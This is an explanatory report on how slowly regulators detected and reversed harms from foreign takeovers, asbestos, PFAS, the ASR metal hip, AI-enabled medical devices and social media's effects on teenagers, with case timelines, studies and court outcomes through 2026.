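Governments that open most of their economy to investors often keep a call-in power for deals that no list forbids. This is a legal power to review something the rules allowed and, if necessary, undo it. In investment law, officials can use it to reopen the purchase of a company after the buyer has taken over. They look for threats to national security, such as a foreign owner's access to military technology or personal data, so the power does not cover most harms to consumers. But these cases are a good test of whether a government can reverse a deal it allowed, because the purchase, the order to undo it and the eventual sale all have dates.

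### The American, British and Chinese versions

Most foreign buyers of American companies can choose whether to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. If they do, the committee has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order a sale. If the buyer doesn't notify the committee, it can still open a review, even of a completed deal, when one of its members suspects a security risk. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), this power never expires.

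A buyer can remove most of the uncertainty by notifying CFIUS of the deal. Once CFIUS clears it, the buyer has a "safe harbor", which means the government can reopen the deal only in special circumstances, such as when the buyer gave false information or broke a condition.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. Buyers need approval before they take control of firms in certain sensitive sectors, such as defence, so that part of the law is permission-first. Other deals may go ahead, but ministers can call them in for review up to five years after closing, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). Ministers must act within six months of learning of the deal. The Act covers deals that closed as early as November 2020.

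China has reviewed foreign investments under its current security rules since 2021, including investments in fields that its negative list leaves open. Chinese law makes the decisions final. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes officials widening these reviews while shortening the list.

In April 2026, China ordered the American company Meta to withdraw from its $2 billion purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own). This was the first prohibition that China disclosed. Manus had moved to Singapore in July 2025, but officials looked at where its technology and engineers came from. Meta had announced the deal four months before the order and, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, had already begun building Manus's technology into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

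### Grindr

Grindr is a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought 60 percent of it in January 2016 and the rest in January 2018, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Forces Kunlun to Unwind 2016 Acquisition of Grindr* (2019) recounts. It did not submit either purchase to CFIUS. Filing was optional, and Kunlun did not think the deal posed a security risk, according to sources cited in Engadget's *Grindr's owner gave staff access to sensitive user data* (2019).

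By 2018 the app had about 27 million users. It held their locations, their private messages and, if they chose to share it, their HIV status. That year Kunlun let engineers in Beijing use the database for several months. CFIUS reportedly ordered Kunlun to restrict their access in September 2018 and in March 2019 asked it to sell Grindr.

In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by June 2020 and to send no user data to China in the meantime. Morris (2019) reported in *After Being Declared a National Security Risk, Grindr Must Find New Owners* that a trustee would take over the app if Kunlun missed the deadline. San Vicente, an investor group, took control in June 2020, almost four and a half years after Kunlun's first purchase.

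The sale could not retrieve any data the engineers had copied. Whitlock's *Beijing Engineers Had Access to Grindr Database, Says Reuters* reports that Reuters found no evidence that the Chinese government had obtained the database, but that does not rule it out. Users cannot change a leaked HIV diagnosis or old message the way they can change a password.

Kunlun paid $243 million in total for Grindr and received $608.5 million in the forced sale, according to WEHO Online's *With the Deal Approved, Grindr Now Is Back in U.S. Ownership* (2020). An order to sell is a weak deterrent if the owner can still more than double its money.

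### Musical.ly and TikTok

The Chinese internet company ByteDance bought Musical.ly in November 2017. Musical.ly was based in Shanghai, but its app for short lip-sync videos was popular with American teenagers. ByteDance did not seek clearance from CFIUS, and in August 2018 it merged the app into TikTok.

CFIUS opened a review in November 2019, after members of Congress raised concerns about censorship and user data. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. ByteDance went to court, the deadline passed, and the Biden administration negotiated over safeguards instead of enforcing the order.

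Congress passed a separate law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after returning to office. A deal closed on 22 January 2026, more than eight years after ByteDance bought Musical.ly and over five years after the first order to sell.

Even then ByteDance gave up only part of its control. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together hold 45 percent of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder with 19.9 percent, and TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising and shopping business. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left unclear who owned the recommendation algorithm. Gordon (2026), in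 *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, found the result very similar to a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

TikTok told a court in 2020 that it had about 11 million monthly American users in January 2018 and about 40 million in October 2019, just before the review opened. By the time the deal closed, the new company counted 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). If the figures are comparable, about four fifths of those users joined after the review began.

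ByteDance had years of data on its users by then, and many businesses relied on the app for customers. A ban would have hurt them immediately, while the security risk remained hard for the public to see. That probably helps explain why two successive presidents declined to enforce one.

### Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales is Britain's largest chip factory. On 5 July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, raised its stake from 14 to 100 percent. Within ten days, Parliament's foreign affairs committee had criticised the government for failing to assess the sale in detail (Sengupta, 2021, *Sovereignty 'must not be up for sale,' warn MPs*).

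Officials then reviewed the deal twice and found no reason to block it. The first review concluded that China already had access to the factory's technology, according to The Independent's *Security review finds no grounds to block Chinese takeover*. In May 2022 the business secretary called the deal in anyway, about six weeks before the legal deadline.

Britain ordered the sale of 86 percent of the factory on 16 November 2022. This was the first time it had used its retrospective powers to undo a completed company purchase, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). The American chipmaker Vishay completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024 for about $177 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia's Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024).

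Nexperia fully owned the plant for 32 months. Very little of that time was spent detecting the problem, because the government had a warning almost immediately. Ministers took about ten months to call the deal in and six more to decide, and the sale took another sixteen.

Much of the damage that worried the government had not happened yet. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) cited the risk that Nexperia might restart work on compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride. It also cited the risk that the factory's links with neighbouring firms might keep those firms out of future security projects. Selling the plant could reduce both risks, but it could not erase anything Nexperia's engineers had already learned there.

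The reversal left the factory's more than 500 workers waiting over a year to learn who would employ them. Nexperia (2022) said it had rescued the business from collapse and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment. It had also offered to stay out of compound semiconductors and give the government a role in managing the plant, and it complained that ministers never discussed the offer.

| Company | Purchase | First known official concern | Order or agreement to sell | Change of control |
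|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | January 2016 | 2018 | May 2019 | June 2020 |
| Musical.ly, later TikTok | November 2017 | 2019 | August 2020 | January 2026 (partial) |
| Newport Wafer Fab | July 2021 | July 2021 | November 2022 | March 2024 |

### How often governments undo closed deals

Such reversals are rare. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS said it had identified thousands of possible deals that nobody had reported to it. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The number of inquiries fell from the year before. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) links the drop to the long government shutdown. Two of the notices companies filed in 2025 ended in a presidential order to sell an American business.

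*It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Katten (2026) counts 60 call-ins, including six of deals that nobody had notified, though White & Case counts only four of that kind. Ministers issued nine final orders, and Katten reports that eight of these let the deal proceed under conditions, so ministers undid at most one completed purchase that year. China publishes no comparable annual count.

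These low numbers could mean that few deals are dangerous, that the threat of a call-in persuades risky buyers to notify first, or that officials miss many dangerous deals. The British figures give some reason to doubt that the threat is strong. The government found 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval, and it fined none of the buyers.

### What the power costs investors

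A buyer without government clearance can lose a company years after paying for it. FTDI's owner bought the British chip firm in December 2021. The government called in the deal for review in November 2023 and ordered the owner to sell a year later. The owner argued in court that the call-in came too late, but lost, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government's FDI Decisions*. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that investors have no right to full compensation for a forced sale, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

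Investors cannot easily predict which deals will cause trouble, because British law deliberately leaves "national security" vague. Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition* (2022) describes the Newport decision as a political balancing act on which the government was divided. British judges can check whether ministers followed the law and acted rationally, but cannot decide for themselves whether a risk exists.

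Governments can use this discretion for political ends. The lawyers at O'Melveny thought the timing of China's order on Manus was "hardly accidental", given China's rivalry with the United States over AI. A government that intervenes may also provoke retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia under a different law, Beijing stopped the company exporting chips from its Chinese factories, according to The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government's semiconductor seizure*.

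Several rules make the power more predictable. Voluntary clearance lets a cautious buyer settle the question before paying, and fixed review periods limit the wait. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67 percent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days lost to government shutdowns. Harder cases can take much longer because companies may withdraw and refile a notice to gain time, as they did 51 times that year. Britain must publish notice of every final order, which helps show how ministers use the power.

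However, the rules that reassure investors can also prevent governments from acting on harms that appear late. Britain's six-month limit runs from when ministers learn of a deal, even if they learn of the danger much later. The Musical.ly purchase became public in November 2017, so a similar limit in the United States would probably have expired about 18 months before CFIUS opened its review. Clearing the deal in 2017 could have caused the same problem, since the safe harbor has no general exception for an app that becomes far more popular. A better rule might let officials reopen a cleared deal if the company passes a stated number of users or starts collecting a new kind of data.

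### Why delay weakens a call-in

Adding a call-in power to a permissive default mainly allows officials to act without waiting for a change in the law. Britain's financial regulator had to wait for such a change before it could act on interest-free credit. Because the call-in power already existed, a minister could order the sale of the Newport factory 16 months after the first warning, even though the government had spent much of that time deciding not to intervene.

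But the power mainly reverses ownership. While officials deliberate, the new owner can copy data and learn how the technology works, and a later sale undoes neither. Customers and workers also come to depend on the business, so an order that would have bothered few people in the first year may be too unpopular to enforce in the fifth. In TikTok's case, the order to sell failed even though the President issued it within nine months of the review opening.

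Temporary restrictions can prevent some of this damage. If the reports are right, CFIUS's most useful step in the Grindr case was its September 2018 order to restrict the Beijing engineers' access, about 21 months before the app changed hands. The committee also imposed interim measures while it reviewed two of the notices filed in 2025. Officials can justify such measures with weaker evidence than a forced sale would need, and they can lift them if the suspicion proves wrong.

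## How late were the harms of chemicals and implants caught?

In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act and gave the FDA general powers over medical devices. The act leaves the EPA to prove that a chemical on the market is dangerous. Both laws let most products already on sale stay on the market without new proof of safety, and the device law gave new products a quick route to market if they resembled old ones.

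### Why the asbestos ban failed

The EPA's first inventory under the Toxic Substances Control Act listed about 62,000 chemicals, and companies could keep selling them untested. The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, so it needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require more. According to Rothschild (2024), the vast majority of chemicals have still not been tested for safety.

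The harms of asbestos should have been easy to catch, because the evidence was plentiful. Industry had used asbestos since the late 1800s, and in 1930 a British government study reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. The United States set its first general workplace limit on asbestos dust in 1971, and American use peaked two years later at about 800,000 tonnes. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure.

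The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies. The final rule, in 1989, phased out almost all asbestos products. The EPA expected the rule to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Act told the EPA to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. The judges read this as ranking the EPA's options by burden, with a ban as the most burdensome. Before choosing a ban, the EPA had to weigh the costs and benefits of the milder options and show that none would reduce the risk enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, but the judges said Congress had not asked for zero risk.

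They also objected that the EPA had ignored the dangers of substitutes, some of which cause cancer themselves, and that parts of the ban cost too much. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million. The whole rule would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

The calculation was harder because the diseases developed slowly. The EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and treated later ones as "unquantified benefits." The judges noted that a twenty-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after the 13 years ended. A longer count would have strengthened the case for a ban. But the judges also wanted the EPA to discount future deaths according to when the injury occurred rather than when the exposure did. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a death 30 years after exposure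 counts for only 41 percent of an immediate one, so this method justifies less regulation of a slow poison than of a fast one that kills as many people.

Some of the criticism was fair, and a better analysis might have answered it. Still, the EPA had spent ten years on asbestos, one of the best-studied poisons in the world, and lost. Only a ban on new uses survived, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Rothschild recounts that people long considered the Act to have no practical force.

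### The 2016 reform and the second ban

In 2016, Congress amended the Act to remove the "least burdensome" test and require the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA must now review existing chemicals on a schedule and make a finding on each new chemical before a company can sell it. New chemicals have moved closer to a permission-first regime, but the EPA still has to prove that an existing chemical is dangerous.

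In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos Americans still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to comply. In June 2025 the agency asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuits over the rule so the EPA could reconsider parts of it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025). The agency then dropped the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

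The ban is still in force. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), because neither the industry groups nor the unions and health groups had shown standing to sue. The court did not decide whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the rule does not cover "legacy" asbestos, such as old insulation in buildings.

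The asbestos ban came 94 years after the British study and 51 years after American use peaked. Workplace limits and lawsuits had already driven most asbestos off the market, so the ban prevented only a small part of the total harm.

The burden of proof remains heavy under the amended Act. In September 2026 the same court threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the rest (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

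### What companies knew about PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. They hardly break down, so people call them "forever chemicals." The American company 3M began making the two best-known forms, PFOA and PFOS, around 1950. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's researchers had found that PFOA enlarged rats' livers. In the mid-1970s, two university scientists detected what looked like PFAS in blood from ordinary blood banks and asked 3M about it. In 1981, DuPont learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and by the mid-1980s it had found the chemical in the water supply near its plant.

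The public learned very little of this until about 2000. That year 3M announced it would stop making PFOS, after telling the EPA that the chemical was in the blood of people across the country. In 2001 Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sent the EPA a large file of DuPont's internal documents. A settlement later paid for a study of about 69,000 people who lived near the plant. In 2012 the study's scientists reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

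The Toxic Substances Control Act had required companies to report evidence of substantial risk all along. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding what it knew about the pregnant worker and the water supply, and DuPont settled for $16.5 million in 2005. The duty to report failed because it relied on the company to judge and disclose evidence against its own product.

The EPA then persuaded manufacturers to phase out PFOA voluntarily by 2015. Levels of PFOA and PFOS in Americans' blood fell steeply, although some companies switched to other PFAS. The EPA did not set binding national limits for drinking water until April 2024, more than two decades after the public warning and about sixty years after DuPont's rat studies. That month it also listed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay for cleanup. An appeals court upheld the listing in August 2026, as Law360's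 *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reported.

### A hip that resembled other hips

Most medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the device in patients. The older device may itself have entered the market this way, so small changes can add up over many generations without a trial.

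Riskier devices normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. But some high-risk types were already on sale in 1976. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2013) explains that companies could sell new versions of these through the 510(k) route until the FDA required premarket approval for them. Artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal cup were one such type.

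DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched a metal hip called the ASR in Europe in 2003. Ordinary artificial hips had a plastic lining that wore out, and surgeons hoped metal would last longer in younger, more active patients. One version of the ASR capped the patient's own thigh bone ("resurfacing"), and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. European rules did not require DePuy to test either version in patients, and the company tested them on machines that simulate walking.

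In the United States, the two versions of DePuy's ASR implant took different routes. Resurfacing was new there, so the FDA required a clinical trial. Cohen (2011) reports in *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, that 4.9 percent of ASR patients in a two-year study broke the bone near the implant, whereas experienced surgeons should see no more than 1 percent a year. The FDA asked DePuy to explain, and the company eventually withdrew its application. The FDA never approved the resurfacing version, though some surgeons used it anyway.

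The ASR XL went through the 510(k) route without such a trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced the implant's claim of equivalence back through 95 different devices and concluded that the FDA had cleared a device that "was never shown to be safe and effective", as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

A small trial would probably have been enough to reveal the ASR's problems, though British regulators told Cohen that trials before launch may be too small and short to find problems like these. Surgeons expect to replace about 1 percent of artificial hips a year, or 2 percent after two years. Australian data later put the two-year figure for ASR resurfacing at 5.16 percent. By the standard formula, a trial of a little over 200 patients would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

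### What Australia's registry found

Australia's surgeons run a national registry of joint replacements, which began in 1999 and covered the whole country by 2002. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* reports that every hospital that does this surgery contributes data, which the registry checks against health department records. The registry mainly tracks revisions, which are operations to replace failed implants. It calls a device an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of its class and the difference is statistically significant.

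*What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that the registry first published concerns about ASR resurfacing in 2006, three years after launch, and named it an outlier in 2007. Graves, the registry's director, told a meeting that the registry had warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

DePuy blamed surgeons' technique and told its sales staff to keep promoting the hip implant. The registry could test that explanation because it recorded how many of these operations each surgeon had done. Surgeons who had done many had the same failure rates as those who had done few, which suggested that the device was at fault.

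The Australian regulator was slow to use the data. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon*, which accompanied a parliamentary inquiry, says the regulator received the 2007 report that September but did not review it until the following May and June. Its expert group did not discuss data from September 2008 until December 2009. That month DePuy withdrew both versions in Australia, where more than 5,500 patients had received one.

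DePuy kept selling the ASR hip elsewhere for another eight months. The registry for England and Wales first reported high revision rates in 2009, three years after Australia's. English and Welsh public hospitals did not have to contribute until 2011, which may partly explain the gap. In April 2010 two researchers from northern England urged the British regulator to ban the ASR. It instead issued a warning about all metal-on-metal hips. The researchers told Cohen that officials had said the regulator would be sued. The regulator replied that the threat of legal action would never influence its decisions.

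DePuy recalled the ASR hip implant worldwide in August 2010, after new British data showed that 12 to 13 percent of patients had needed a revision within five years. About 93,000 people had received one. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) puts the revision rate at 44 percent after ten years, while British guidance calls for less than 5 percent. The recall could not undo the damage, because worn metal had destroyed muscle and bone around some of the joints, and second implants fail more often than first ones.

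| Product | Launch | First credible public warning | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, United States | Late 1800s | 1930 (Britain) | Dust limit 1971, ban 2024 |
| PFOA and PFOS, United States | About 1950 | About 2000 | Drinking water limits 2024 |
| ASR hip, Australia | 2003 | 2006 | Company withdrawal, December 2009 |
| ASR hip, worldwide | 2003 | 2006 (Australia) | Company recall, August 2010 |

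The ASR hip implant comes close to a natural experiment, since the same product was monitored under different systems of post-market surveillance. Australia's registry clearly found the problem sooner. It also changed what surgeons did. Their use of the resurfacing version fell most sharply in 2007, before DePuy or the regulator had acted.

But Australians were not better protected overall. They were more likely to receive the hip than people in England and Wales, which had about 10,000 ASR patients in a population two and a half times as large as Australia's. Most of the Australian patients had the ASR XL, which the registry did not name as an outlier until 2008. The comparison understates the value of registries, however, because surgeons abroad could read the Australian reports, and British registry data prompted the worldwide recall.

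Even after problems with the ASR were detected, DePuy could keep selling it while disputing the evidence, and DePuy itself decided to end sales in both cases. The FDA took even longer to change its rules. It proposed requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in January 2013, and the requirement took effect in May 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

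Nearly all medical devices that use AI, many of which analyse scans or heart signals, now enter the American market through the 510(k) route. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

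In one study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company. This does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways. The study also left out faults that companies fixed through ordinary software updates.

A later study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. Of the 903 devices it followed, companies recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. They recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a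 year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

Early recalls suggest that some faults are easy to notice once hospitals start using a device. These recalls reveal little about slower harms, such as a program that misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients. Finding those harms would require data on patient outcomes, which few developers have collected (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

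Existing reporting systems also miss many problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer provides confirming data. Companies could still launch devices quickly. Under such a rule, DePuy would have had to address the registry's figures to keep selling the ASR XL, instead of waiting for someone else to prove that the hip was at fault.

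## How late were the harms of social media and automated driving caught?

Companies keep changing apps and automated cars through software updates, whereas a metal hip stays the same after a surgeon fits it. Instagram opened in October 2010 as a photo-sharing app that showed posts in the order people made them. It began ranking posts by predicted interest in 2016 and added Reels, a feed of short videos, in 2020. In 2014, Tesla started selling cars with the cameras and sensors needed for automatic steering, and it switched that feature on a year later. An inspector who examined either product at launch would have missed most of the features people later used.

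### Why companies could release features untested

No general American law requires companies to test social media features for safety before release. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts collecting data from children under 13, but does not address how a feed affects a fifteen-year-old.

That left lawsuits as the main remedy, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocked many of them because it generally protects online companies from claims over what their users post. The digital rights group EFF defends the law because services would struggle to carry users' speech on an enormous scale if any post could lead to a lawsuit. But parents who sued Instagram over a daughter's eating disorder would probably lose, since other users had posted the harmful material.

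Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps, such as endless scrolling, notifications and visible "like" counts. A federal judge in California let most of these claims proceed in 2023 and 2024, ruling that Section 230 covered some features and not others. In August 2026 an appeals court refused to stop more than 3,000 of the suits, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not spare companies from being sued, so the companies had appealed too early.

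### The warnings of 2017 and 2021

In November 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and three colleagues published an analysis of large American surveys. It found that depression and suicide among teenagers had risen since about 2010, and that teenagers who spent more time on social media and other screens reported more symptoms. Other researchers could check the data, and several soon disputed the conclusion. If this counts as the first credible warning, Instagram's detection lag was seven years.

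The best-known warning came in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Meta (then called Facebook). According to one slide, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta objected that some of the samples were small and that many teenagers said Instagram helped them. The slide was weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, because it relied on girls' own explanations of their feelings. But the leak showed that Meta had been studying a possible harm for years while outsiders had little evidence about it.

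The US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, issued a formal advisory in May 2023, but it bound nobody.

### How large is the effect on teenagers?

Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers' mental health, and some doubt that it does any on average. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 American and British adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being.

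A more recent study followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years. According to Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids*, those who increased their use of social media did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. An Australian study of more than 100,000 children found that moderate users did better than both heavy users and children who used no social media, according to AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use*. Neither study assigned children to use more or less, so other differences between the children could hide an effect of social media or be mistaken for one.

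The best evidence of harm comes from experiments and from studies that resemble them. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students who had just gained access with students who did not have it yet. They estimated in 2022 that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment in 2020 found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram.

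These effects are small for an average person but could matter across a population. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and the 10 percent of students above a cutoff are classed as depressed. If everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6 percent, which is about 16 more students per thousand.

The experiments also measure only what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while everyone else stays, whereas parents worry about harm from a whole generation growing up on these apps. A teenager who quits alone may miss out on friends' plans. According to ScienceBlog, a 2026 review of all 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media found that none included anyone under 16. The reviewers used this to argue against bans. But most of the trials reported benefits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social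 media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, and the reviewers set these results aside because of weaknesses in the methods.

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that the harm is large enough to change national statistics, but they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether social media was a main cause of the decline in the 2010s. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* adds that average mental health and the safety of the apps are separate questions. An app could leave the average unchanged while exposing a few children to blackmail over sexual images. The studies of adults make a small average harm plausible, but they are consistent with a wide range of effects on children aged 12 or 13.

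At a trial in New Mexico in 2026, the state's expert Zachary Ward gave a much bolder estimate: 21 percent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Ward adjusted a 2023 survey for other influences and drew on published research, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether social media made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spent more time on it. Meta's experts testified that the science had not established a causal link. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court sided with Ward and called the analysis by Meta's experts too restrictive. A civil court can act on the weight of the evidence without waiting for scientists to agree.

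### Who held the data

Outside researchers mostly had to ask teenagers to estimate their own screen time. Meta knew what each user saw and for how long, and it could change a feature for some users and compare them with the rest.

In November 2019, Instagram and Facebook began a trial that hid "like" counts, partly to relieve the anxiety the counts caused teenagers, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). In 2021, Meta let users choose whether to hide the counts.

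In a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta shut the project down without publishing the result, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The company said the study's method was flawed. The result was consistent with published experiments, so releasing it would probably not have settled the dispute, but it would have made those experiments harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders who did not understand the product.

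The New Mexico trial revealed other internal findings. A 2018 report described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like." In June 2019, staff found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex. In 2022, Meta estimated that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Meta regularly published reports on rule-breaking content, but an expert for the state testified that they measured what Meta's systems caught, not what teenagers encountered.

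Social media had no independent record like Australia's hip registry, so the company with the most to lose from a finding of harm also controlled most of the evidence.

### Australia's age limit and the American trials

Australia passed the first national law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Companies removed about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

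That figure exaggerates the change. Australia has about two and a half million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or unused. When eSafety surveyed families three months later, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Many children had kept their accounts, opened new ones or got past the age checks, and eSafety began investigating five platforms (eSafety, 2026). It is too early to know whether the law has improved anyone's mental health.

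Several US states passed laws on children's use of social media from 2023 onward, but courts blocked many of them on free-speech grounds. The first large changes came from trials.

Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. Both companies have appealed. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms and imposed a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. In August the judge in that case ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new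 child safeguards for Meta* noted that the order set no deadline for these features. Meta said it would appeal.

The broadest result came on 26 August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to a coalition of states and territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement came eight days into a California trial in a case brought by several states. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the proposed settlement would give teenagers a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allowed it. Instagram and Facebook would also hide like counts from teenagers, almost seven years after Meta first tried hiding them. The terms needed court approval to become binding.

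Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of the settlement money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour. This condition addresses a real difficulty, because if only one company restricts teenagers, they may just move to its rivals. The settlement does not remove endless scrolling.

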